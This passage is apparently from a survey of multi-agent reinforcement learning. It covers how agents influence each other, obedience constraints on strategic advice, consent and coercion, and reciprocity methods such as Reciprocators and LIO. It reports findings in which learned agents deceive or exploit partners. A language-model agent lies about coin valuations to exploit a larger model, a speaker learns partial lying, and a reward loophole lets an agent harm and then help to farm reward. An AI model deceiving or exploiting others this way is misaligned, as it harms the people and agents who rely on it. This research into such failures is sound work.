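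Here P(s) is the probability of situation s, φ(b | s) is the probability that the speaker recommends action b in situation s, and w is the listener's payoff. The condition must hold for every recommended action b and every alternative b′.

In the letters example, let x be the share of weak students that the professor recommends. The constraint on recommending a hire is

1/3 × 1 × (1 − 0) + 2/3 × x × (−1 − 0) ≥ 0

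which gives x ≤ 1/2. That is the professor's limit on lying. The obedience constraint is therefore a benefit condition of a weak kind, because it compares following the advice only with the listener's other responses to the same advice. The comparison leaves out what an honest speaker would have said.

In the textbook version, the speaker commits to a policy for choosing messages and tells the listener what it is before anything happens, so the listener can decide in advance whether to trust it. Lin and colleagues drop that assumption, since two learning agents have to discover through experience whether to trust each other. Early in training the speaker's messages are close to random, the listener learns to ignore them, and after that neither agent can improve matters alone. Recommending exact actions makes this worse, because the listener must either obey or ignore the speaker. They therefore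 let the speaker send messages about the situation instead and extend the constraint to

Σ d(s) φ(m | s) Σ [ π(b | m) − π(b | m′) ] W(s, b) ≥ 0

with the outer sum over situations and the inner sum over the listener's actions. Here d(s) is how often situation s comes up, π(b | m) is the probability that the listener answers message m with action b, and W is the listener's expected return. On average, the listener's response to the message it received must be at least as good for it as its response to any other message would have been. Training subtracts a penalty from the speaker's objective when the constraint fails and pays nothing extra when the listener gains by a wide margin, so this works like the loss-only charges on influence.

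In the letters game, listeners ended up ignoring speakers trained without the constraint, and both sides got no reward. Speakers trained with it learned the professor's best policy, including its lies. An older method called DIAL, which trains the speaker to help the listener, produced honest letters. Lin and colleagues judge their method mainly by the speaker's reward, and they add up both sides' rewards to check that the partly deceptive speaker does no damage overall. But the total doesn't show the problem here, because it is 2/3 with either honest letters or the professor's best policy, and only the split between the two sides changes.

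They also tested a game called Reaching Goals, in which the listener walks around a small grid looking for green apples it can't see. The speaker knows where they are, but earns points only when the listener reaches a red one. The constraint alone was not enough in this longer game. While learning, the speaker also had to account for how its messages affected the listener's choices.

A designer can require more than obedience, such as a definite gain for the listener rather than just no loss. When Lin and colleagues tried this, the speaker became more honest as the required gain went up. In the letters game, the company averages 1/3 − 2x/3 points per student, so requiring at least 0.1 would limit the professor to recommending 35 per cent of the weak students.

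All of this requires information about the listener that the listener's freedom to ignore the speaker was supposed to make unnecessary. Training the speaker uses both the listener's policy and an estimate of the listener's expected return. In *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2021), the designer's success also depends on accurate beliefs about how the agents decide.

A patient listener has another defence. Lin and colleagues point out that the company could refuse to hire anybody for a while, even though hiring would benefit it, to force the professor to be more honest. They treat this as a difficulty for the theory because it makes the listener's best policy hard to define. But for the listener, being able to force more honesty this way is the main value of the right to refuse.

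### Voluntary contracts

Agents can also make binding agreements, as *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposes for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Before play, an agent can propose a contract that transfers reward between agents under stated conditions. The contract takes effect only if the others accept it. The paper proves that if the agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, perfectly strategic agents will always end up with the largest possible total reward. It also reports experiments on one-move games and on simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

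Suppose blocking the gate gives A 2 points and opening it gives A nothing. Without a contract, A blocks, which leaves A with 2 and B with an expected 1. B then offers to pay A if the gate is open. A accepts any payment above 2, and B gains from any payment below 8. With a payment of 5, A gets 5 and B expects 9 − 5 = 4, so both do better than without the contract. A doesn't need to know what the right side is worth to B, because B's acceptance provides that information.

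As in the letters example, B's share may be tiny. If A makes the only offer and knows B's limit, it can demand 7.9 points and leave B with 1.1, which is still more than B would get by refusing. Contracts and obedience constraints therefore protect an agent only relative to its fallback (what it gets if it refuses), so they offer little protection when that fallback is poor.

### What the other agent would have agreed to

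Often there is nobody to ask for consent, or no time to ask. A pedestrian about to step in front of a car can't consider an offer. In such cases people appeal to hypothetical consent, which is what someone would have agreed to under good conditions.

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) argues that software agents should seek the consent of anyone their actions may harm, and sets out the conditions that make actual consent valid. Anyone who claims that a person would hypothetically consent has to assume the same conditions. The last column applies these conditions to B at the gate.

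| Criterion | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The consent is an observable communication | A takes B's silence as a yes |
| Free will | Nobody coerces the person consenting | A will block unless B agrees |
| Truth | The person's relevant beliefs are true and complete | B doesn't know what is on the left |
| Capacity | The person is fit to decide, pays attention and means to consent | B never met this situation in training |
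| Statutes | The person meets legal requirements, such as age | The system's rules forbid the deal |
| Power | The other party doesn't subjugate the person | A controls the only gate |
| Honesty | The other party doesn't mislead the person | A tells B that the right side is empty |

Most consent in computing fails several of these tests. Websites disclose what they will do with users' data and ask users to accept. Users can't work out how companies will combine and share the data, and they can't negotiate the terms, so Singh calls consent in computing "often misguided or ill-intentioned".

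Tacit consent is weaker still. John Locke held that people consent to a government by living under it. Singh cites Hanna Pitkin's reply that this makes consent meaningless, because a government would then have the same authority over those who refuse as over those who agree. A designer who said that B consents to A's influence by staying in the environment would be repeating Locke's argument, and B usually can't leave. Pitkin thought it better to ask whether a government deserves obedience. The answer doesn't depend on whether anyone consented, but someone has to give it on the subject's behalf.

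One way to fill in the answer is to list the objections a well-informed person might raise. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, collected such objections from moral philosophy. They treat influence as acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrong, and they sort those properties into five groups:

- **Secrecy.** The person doesn't know that someone means to influence them, or how.
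- **Harm.** The influence makes them worse off.
- **Agency.** It removes options, attaches costs or rewards to them, goes ahead without consent, bypasses reason or is too hard to resist.
- **Privacy.** It misuses personal information or is part of mass surveillance.
- **Exogeneity.** It serves outside interests instead of the person's own, or gives one group power over another.

A benefit condition rules out only harmful influence. If A walled off the left side at the gate, B would go right every time and expect 10 instead of 9, so the influence would pass any benefit condition based on B's return, even though it removed an option. A simple reward-maximising agent loses nothing when a worse option disappears, but a person might object, and might have had a reason for going left that A didn't know about. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues allow exceptions on both sides. A physiotherapy robot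 that hides a stroke patient's true progress deceives the patient, perhaps to the patient's benefit.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives a more exact test for when A may override what B is trying to do. It describes each agent by an action plan, which states what the agent will do and for what reasons. Without B's informed consent, A shouldn't adopt a plan that it must believe conflicts with one of B's ethical plans. The plans don't conflict if both actions could happen together or if the reasons for them could never both apply.

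In their example, a person means to cross the road to catch a bus, provided no cars are coming. A car is coming that the person hasn't seen, and a bystander pulls them back. The two actions conflict, but the reasons behind them don't, because the person planned to cross only if the road was clear and the bystander planned to act if it wasn't, so the two plans never apply at the same time. The bystander has therefore used force without violating the person's autonomy.

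Under this test, A may block the gate if the right side has become dangerous and B plans to go there only when it is safe, but not to protect A's own apples. However, A has to know B's reasons as well as B's goal, and A can justify almost anything if it describes B's plan in a way that suits A. Kim and colleagues say that whether coercion violates autonomy depends on how one formulates the plans.

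For an agent with a fixed reward function, hypothetical consent adds little to a benefit condition. A fully informed B that cares only about its return would agree to exactly those actions that raise it. The idea matters more for people, who care how others treat them, and for agents whose preferences can change. (Unambiguous desirability is a demanding relative of it.)

### The Axiom of Consent and its later tests

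The most ambitious attempt to build multi-agent coordination on consent appeared in January 2026. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, started from the principle that actions affecting agents need those agents' authorization in proportion to their stakes. From this Farzulla built a formula for "friction", the difficulty agents have in coordinating:

F = σ(1 + ε)/(1 + α)

Here σ is how much is at stake, ε is the amount of information lost in communication, and α is how closely the agents' goals agree, from −1 to 1. With σ = 1 and no lost information, friction is 0.5 when the agents' goals agree completely (α = 1), 1 when their goals are unrelated (α = 0), and 2 when α = −0.5. Farzulla also argued that arrangements with less friction last longer, so systems would tend towards respecting consent without anyone having to insist on it.

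Farzulla's later tests did not bear this out. A revised version of the paper, dated August 2026, summarises them. The experiments used agents that moved a supply of resources, each towards its own target amounts, and lost reward for missing them. Farzulla varied how similar the targets were and how much noise there was in what the agents observed. Farzulla found four ways in which the set-up could produce a false result:

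- The procedure for generating agents with opposed goals didn't actually produce opposed goals, which created a misleading U-shaped curve.
- The number standing for "stakes" multiplied every loss, so higher stakes raised the measured losses by simple arithmetic.
- Agreement between agents mattered when they moved the same resource, but Farzulla had taken this for a general law. For agents that learned independently, each with its own copy of the resource, the effect had to vanish.
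- The early results came from late in training, while agents were still learning and trying random actions, and so didn't measure how good their finished policies were.

With these faults repaired, the formula predicted losses less accurately than a model that estimated the effect of each factor separately. The formula also predicted that lost information would matter less when agents' goals agree, but the repaired experiment suggested the opposite. The experiment still supported one narrower result, that agents with similar targets lose less when they have to share a resource.

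These tests provide little evidence for or against consent itself, because none of the agents ever authorised anything. Farzulla now presents the axiom as a moral principle separate from the formula, and warns against treating a lack of conflict as evidence of consent, because repression also suppresses conflict.

The revision also states the principle more exactly. A decision has authorization at threshold θ if

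total stake of those who consent ≥ θ × total stake of everyone affected

and the axiom is the case θ = 1, in which everyone with any stake has a veto. Suppose the difference between Open and Block is worth 8 points to B and 2 to A. B then holds 80 per cent of the stake, so at a threshold of 75 per cent B's consent is enough to open the gate. At θ = 1 neither Open nor Block has authorization, because one of the two agents objects to each. What happens then depends on who set the default. Farzulla's answer is to count whoever designed the default as part of the decision, which means that the default needs authorization too.

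### Agreement under threat

Suppose A gains nothing by blocking the gate and would normally leave it unattended, so that B expects 8 points. A announces that it will block the gate unless B hands over 7 points, and that it will open the gate if B does. B expects 1 point if it refuses and 9 − 7 = 2 if it agrees, so it agrees. B fully understood the terms, accepted them in advance and did better than by refusing, but it is still 6 points worse off than if A had never been there.

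The philosopher Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by comparing each with a baseline. A threat makes refusing worse than it would otherwise have been, while an offer makes agreeing better. Nozick considered two baselines: the course of events people would normally expect and the one they are morally entitled to expect. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to stop if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers.

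The ordinary day is an on-policy baseline. If A always blocks the gate for agents that don't pay, B's expected return without paying is 1, so a designer using this baseline would record A's demand as a benefit of 1 point. An inaction baseline correctly records a loss of 6, but it wouldn't help in the slave's case if the owner could "do nothing" by leaving the slave in chains. The designer therefore has to judge what B is owed without relying on the agreement. A defender of consent can reply only that this is one judgement about a fallback, which may be easier to make than a running estimate of B's welfare.

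### Options worsened beforehand

A can get B's consent without a threat by shutting the gate first and then offering to open it for 6 points. With the gate already shut, B can expect 1 point if it refuses and 3 if it accepts, even after giving A the 6 points, so B does better to accept. This is the same as the staged rescue, except that B consents to the trade. The professor who abolishes the company's test before writing letters is doing the same thing.

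Farzulla's revision deals with this by asking about consent at each stage. One procedure may set the options, another choose among them, and a third carry out the choice. Someone who picks the less harmful of two imposed options has authorised that choice but not whoever removed the other options. On this view, B paid but never consented to A's first move, shutting the gate.

A designer can apply the same idea by setting the fallback at its value before A's first relevant action. B then gets 3, against a fallback of 8, so the deal fails. That first action can be hard to identify in a long game, where A may have weakened B's position gradually for reasons that were innocent at the time. The designer then needs an inaction baseline for the whole episode.

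### Agreement produced by manipulation

B may agree because A has misled it. Under Singh's criteria of truth and honesty, such agreement doesn't count as consent, and *SHAPE* lists hidden intentions and hidden methods. These criteria are harder to apply to a learning agent. The professor's letters contain some true information, and the company hires on the recommendation even though it understands exactly how often the letters are wrong. If the company knows the professor's policy, it isn't clear that anyone has deceived it. If it doesn't know the policy, it is relying on a guess about the professor's honesty.

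Requiring a minimum gain for B limits this kind of manipulation without having to define deception, but someone has to measure the gain. Asking B again afterwards is easier and works if B can discover what happened, but fails if A has changed what B wants. Singh asks whether consent is the right standard when the person giving it is desperate, and suggests that neither a record of what the person said nor their state of mind is enough to decide this alone.

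### People nobody asked

An agreement between A and B protects only A and B. Suppose a third agent, C, would collect 6 points on the right after B has passed, but B could have those points if C stayed out. B can give A 3 points to shut the gate after B goes through. A and B both consent and gain 3 points each, while C loses 6 and has no say. Bystanders whom an assistant disempowers are in C's position, even if the user has agreed to everything the assistant does.

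The natural reply is to ask everyone affected for consent. In Singh's example of a photo-sharing app, sharing a picture of Alice with her friends requires the friends' consent as well as hers. Kim and colleagues handle cases where nobody can say in advance who will suffer, such as a bomb thrown into a crowd. The bomber can't know whose plans the bomb will ruin but must know that it will ruin somebody's, and they count that as a violation against the group.

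Requiring everyone's consent gives each agent a veto. If C's whole stake in the gate were a tenth of a point, C could still hold up an agreement worth 8 points to B until another agent gave it something in return for agreeing. Farzulla accepts that unanimity may be unworkable for this reason and says that a designer may use a lower threshold, as long as nobody describes the result as everyone's consent. With a lower threshold, agents have a reason to exaggerate their stakes, so the designer has to check their claims by estimating how much each agent stands to gain or lose.

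## What is lost when an agent may only benefit others

An agent that helps no matter what its partner does gives the partner no reason to help in return. A strict benefit condition can produce such an agent, because it rewards every act of help and forbids punishment. Du and colleagues argue that an agent meeting strangers must be able to cooperate with partners who reciprocate and resist those who try to exploit it. Rewarding the agent for its partner's gain does not discourage exploitation.

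### A game with two gates

Suppose A and B each control a gate on the other's path and meet for ten rounds. (This example doesn't come from the cited papers.) An agent that opens its gate loses 2 points and gives the other agent 8. If both open, each gains 6, and if both block, neither gains anything. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each agent scores 2 points more by blocking, whatever the other does.

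If A receives a bonus of half a point for every point it brings B, opening earns A 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2 in every round, so A always opens. The table compares this agent with one that plays tit-for-tat, which means opening in the first round and then copying B's previous move. Each cell gives A's total and then B's, excluding the bonus.

| A's behaviour | B always blocks | B always opens | B plays its best reply |
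|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens | −20, 80 | 60, 60 | −20, 80 |
| Tit-for-tat | −2, 8 | 60, 60 | 52, 62 |

If A always opens, B does best by blocking every time. If A plays tit-for-tat, B does best by opening until the last round and then blocking, because A can no longer respond. If the game against tit-for-tat has no last round, B does best by always opening, as long as its discount factor is above 0.25.

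Trained agents have the same weakness. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), pairs of language models divided ten coins in each round. A coin was worth 10 points to one agent and 1 to the other, and neither could see the other's valuation, so they exchanged messages first. Agents trained on the pair's total reward averaged 49.9 points each when playing with each other. Against greedy agents they averaged 17.5, while the greedy agents averaged 50.6.

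*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) found that when two agents differed in empathy, the less empathic one earned more, and its advantage grew with the difference in empathy. The more empathic agent could learn to predict its exploiter, but it could not withdraw cooperation because its empathy was fixed.

### How a Reciprocator keeps score

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) designed an alternative in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. Their agents, called Reciprocators, earn a reward for returning both the good and the harm that others do to them. The calculation starts with VI(A→B), the value influence of A's latest action on B, measured against an on-policy baseline. A Reciprocator A also keeps a running influence balance with B:

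balance now = previous balance + VI(B→A) − VI(A→B)

Its extra reward at each step is

reciprocal reward = previous balance × VI(A→B)

If B has done more for A than A has done for B, the balance is positive and A earns a reward for helping B. If B has done net harm, the balance is negative and A earns a reward for harming B, because multiplying the negative balance by A's negative influence on B gives a positive number. The designer chooses how much this reward counts relative to A's task reward. The formula subtracts A's own influence so that the balance can return to zero once A has reciprocated, and A doesn't keep punishing or rewarding B indefinitely.

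In the two-gate game, suppose each agent has so far opened half the time. Counting only the current round, opening has a value influence of +4 on the other agent and blocking has one of −4. If A opens in round one and B blocks, A's balance is −4 − 4 = −8. In round two, A earns −8 × −4 = +32 for blocking and −32 for opening. The balance stays at −8 while both agents block, and returns to zero once B opens while A is still blocking.

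### Results for Reciprocators

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. The opponents were:

- **a naive learner**, which treats other agents as a fixed part of its environment
- **LOLA**, which works out how its own policy will affect the opponent's next learning step
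- **M-MAML**, which learns a starting policy that will do well once both sides have learned
- **M-FOS**, which practises on many complete training runs to discover how its opponents learn

| Opponent | Reciprocator's score | Opponent's score | A naive learner's score against that opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 |
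| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.28 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 |

The Reciprocator came close to full cooperation with every opponent, and only M-FOS outscored it.

The second test was Coins, in which two agents, each assigned a colour, collect coins of both colours on a grid. Any coin earns the collector 1 point, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Agents that take every coin they find average zero. Two Reciprocators learned to collect their own colours and averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for a version of LOLA that has to estimate its opponent's policy. A Reciprocator also led a naive learner to prefer coins of the learner's own colour, without reducing the number of coins the learner collected. M-FOS reduced that number by reaching the coins first.

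Zhou and colleagues use these results to argue that active influence is better than unconditional kindness. They write that agents with altruistic, empathic or inequity-averse rewards may do less harm themselves, but have "no way of regulating the behavior of other, less magnanimous agents". This is true of an agent that always opens the gate, but too strong for inequity aversion, since agents in Harvest that disliked having less than others fined overharvesters.

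Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) later retested the Reciprocator in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, with much less favourable results. Using the formula published in the original paper, it failed to shape a naive learner in all eight runs, but with the released code it succeeded in all eight. They then entered the released version in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, where mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points a round and mutual defection gave each 1. It finished seventh of nine, and all eight opponents outscored it head to head. In its match with the naive learner, the Reciprocator averaged 1.08 points and the learner averaged 1.93.

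The scores covered all 50 matches from a random start, so they included the points lost by punishing opponents before those opponents had changed. Reciprocators did better with other Reciprocators, and came second when Lee and colleagues ranked methods across four games by how well copies of each method played together. The retest of Coins is uninformative because a pair of naive learners passed the same test in one of its two control runs, with no Reciprocator present. The Coins tournament was also too short to show much, since it ran for 16 episodes and the original effect took about 25 to appear.

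### Reciprocity in language models

A related method has worked with language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, change the learning update instead of the reward. An agent's advantage is how much better things went for it than it expected. The method adds this term to the weight on each of the agent's actions:

β × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × (the other agent's current advantage)

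where β sets the strength. As in a Reciprocator's reward, the first factor records how the interaction has gone for the agent and the second measures what is good for its partner. An agent that has done well learns to help, and one that has done badly learns to do the opposite. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result closely resembled tit-for-tat.

Piche and colleagues adapted this method to train a seven-billion-parameter model to divide coins. The trained agents averaged 41.6 points when playing each other, while unconditional cooperators averaged 49.9. Against greedy agents, however, the trained agents got 26.2 points to their opponents' 30.0, while the unconditional cooperators got 17.5 to 50.6. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed reciprocating one, the new agent learned to cooperate. The same training against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model running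 with low reasoning effort, produced an agent that exploited the larger model, sometimes by lying about which of them valued the coins more.

Training was unreliable, and two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. The reciprocating agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points while the cooperators earned 37.1. An agent that cooperates to avoid punishment loses that reason to cooperate when its partner never punishes.

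### Why the baselines change slowly

A Reciprocator judges B's actions against a baseline of what B usually does, so B can try to change the baseline. Suppose B opens its gate one time in ten and A's baseline already reflects this. A expects 0.8 points from B's move, so a block counts as −0.8 and an opening as +7.2. Nine blocks and one opening add up to zero, and B owes nothing. If A's baseline instead dated from when B opened half the time, the same ten moves would add up to −9 × 4 + 4 = −32.

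Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the baselines on stored experience from several past episodes. In the main Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, they updated the baselines only every ten episodes. This also makes training more stable, because the reward changes less while the agent is learning from it.

Slow updating only delays the problem. Zhou and colleagues note that the reciprocal reward shrinks when an opponent's policy stays the same for many episodes. Persistent defection eventually becomes normal, and the Reciprocator returns to following its task reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it then defects too, so it isn't exploited, but it no longer pushes the opponent to improve.

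Predictable cooperation also stops counting as influence. In one version of the experiment, a Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues explain that once the naive learner cooperated predictably, its measured influence fell towards zero. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the learner, until the reciprocal reward made cooperation worthwhile again.

### The case against retaliation

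Retaliating depends on the same uncertain estimates as helping does. In these experiments, Reciprocators could see the full state of the game and every agent's actions and rewards. An agent that has to guess at these may punish a partner for harm the partner didn't cause.

Even rare mistakes can greatly reduce rewards. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents play the two-gate game indefinitely and each occasionally makes the wrong move. After one accidental block, the agents take turns blocking each other, and another mistake can lead to mutual blocking. In the long run all four combinations of moves are equally common, so each agent averages (6 + 8 − 2 + 0)/4 = 3 points a round instead of 6, however small the error rate. Two agents that always try to open, and each fail 1 per cent of the time, average 5.94.

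A Reciprocator's running balance can stop this chain. If both agents agree on the size of every effect, their balances are equal and opposite. After B's accidental block, A earns a reward for blocking once and B earns one for opening, which returns both balances to zero in a single round.

But suppose each agent overestimates effects on itself by half, so that it counts the other's block as −6 and its own as −4. If both block by accident, each balance changes by −6 + 4 = −2, and both agents now earn a reward for blocking again. Each further round of blocking lowers both balances by another 2, so the reward for punishment keeps growing. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) guards against this escalation by capping the response to any one deviation and weakening reciprocity when trust is low.

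The published reward also has a loophole, which appears if B has no effect on A at all. Write v for A's value influence on B at each step. Starting from a balance of zero, A's total reciprocal reward, without discounting, is

½ (Σ v² − final balance²)

Squaring makes v positive whether A helped or harmed B, so A earns most by influencing B strongly in both directions and finishing with a balance near zero. If A blocks the gate once, it earns nothing but creates a balance of +4. Opening the gate next time earns 4 × 4 = 16, although B has gained nothing overall. If A opened the gate both times, its reward would be −16. This is the same strategy as the staged rescue, and it works until the baseline learns to predict the pattern.

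The ability to change how others learn can also serve purely selfish ends. Lee and colleagues trained an agent to maximise only its own return over a whole run, except when it played copies of itself. By the last match against a naive learner, the naive learner was cooperating in 93 per cent of rounds and the trained agent in 16 per cent. Over the run, the naive learner averaged 0.90 points a round and the trained agent 3.96. Two copies of the trained agent cooperated with each other in 93 per cent of rounds, but when copies met in training, each was rewarded with the pair's average return.

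### Judging benefit over the whole interaction

One compromise is to let A harm B at one step as long as B gains over the whole interaction. In the two-gate game, B would have zero without A, since nobody would open its gate. Against tit-for-tat, B can't finish below zero. Each time B loses 2 points by opening, A opens in the next round and gives B 8. A can't respond to an opening in the last round, but B gains more than that from A's unconditional opening in the first round. Tit-for-tat therefore passes a whole-interaction benefit condition against every possible B, although a step-by-step rule with an on-policy baseline would count its blocks as harm.

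The experiments give this standard some support. A naive learner scored −1.06 against a Reciprocator and −1.98 against another naive learner, so it was better off with a partner that punished it. Even in the retest, where the Reciprocator did badly, the naive learner scored 1.93, well above the 1 point it would have earned from mutual defection.

The standard still depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an A that always opens, a B that always blocks would get 80 points, but it gets 8 against tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat fails the standard. The standard also lets A make up for gratuitous harm with a later benefit. A designer could require that the harm itself lead to the benefit by changing B's behaviour, but this rules out punishing an agent that has stopped learning.

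### Withholding help instead of inflicting harm

In the two-gate game, tit-for-tat affects B only by opening the gate or leaving it shut. With an inaction baseline, leaving it shut has a value influence of zero, so a rule against harm permits it. The bonus for every opening made A exploitable. A designer can therefore forbid harm and still let A resist exploitation, as long as A is free to stop helping.

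Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built an agent called LASE that works this way. LASE gives each partner a share of its own reward, and the share depends on how much the partner's latest action helped it:

share = (LASE's expected return − its average over the partner's likely actions) / (largest − smallest possible return)

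With several partners, LASE also divides by their number. If the result is negative, it neither gives nor takes anything. The formula uses LASE's own expected return, so it requires an estimate of what the partner was likely to do, but not of how well the partner is doing.

Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent with three selfish learners in Cleanup. Its gifts led one of them to clean the river while LASE and the other two collected apples. An agent trained on the group's total reward raised that total by a similar amount, but it did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. In another test, LASE gave more to a partner that always cleaned than to one that only went after apples.

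But the formula has the on-policy weakness. If B opens A's gate with probability p, the share for opening is (8 − 8p)/8 = 1 − p. B receives half of A's reward if it opens half the time, a tenth if it opens nine times in ten, and nothing once A is certain it will open. In the experiments, random exploration and imperfect predictions kept the share from falling to zero. Replacing the prediction with equal odds for every action would keep the share at a half, and Kong and colleagues found that this version gave away more reward and performed only slightly worse.

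Withholding works only if A has something B wants and can deny it to B alone. An agent in Cleanup that stops cleaning also punishes everyone who did their part, and nobody in Harvest can keep a single overharvester out of the orchard. Reputation can help by bringing in other agents. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no influence reward and trains agents to trace how their actions and their signals about others change reputations, and how those reputations affect their own later rewards.

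### Paying others to cooperate

A can also give B points for cooperating. If A gives B 3 points each time B opens its gate in the two-gate game, a selfish B gains 1 point by opening and A gains 5, even if A keeps its own gate shut.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* trains agents, called LIO agents, to set such incentives. Each has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which takes the others' actions as input and gives each of them a reward between zero and a fixed maximum. The agents play an episode, and the recipients learn from their task rewards and incentive rewards together. They then play again, and each giver adjusts its incentive function according to how the recipients' new behaviour affected its own task reward, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave.

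The second episode matters because a reward has no effect on the recipient's behaviour until the recipient has learned from it. Standard reinforcement learning agents that treated giving rewards as another action succeeded only sometimes. Pairs of LIO agents came close to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to the best possible total reward in Escape Room, where one agent has to lose some reward by pulling a lever so that another can leave. In Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected apples and rewarded the cleaner.

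The payments don't come out of the payer's task reward, so they add new reward to the game. Kong and colleagues point out that this changes the original dilemma. LIO agents also can't refuse a payment, though they could refuse a voluntary contract. The paper warns that an agent might use incentives to exploit others, and one of its experiments shows how this can happen.

When a LIO agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with an ordinary selfish learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. Cooperating with a defector gives the learner −3 from the game instead of −2, so any incentive above 1 makes cooperation worthwhile. With an incentive of 1.1, the learner ends up with −1.9, which is barely better than mutual defection and far worse than the −1 it would get if both cooperated. Its task reward alone is one point lower than under mutual defection. The LIO agent can't give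 negative incentives, but it can still lower the learner's task reward by defecting.
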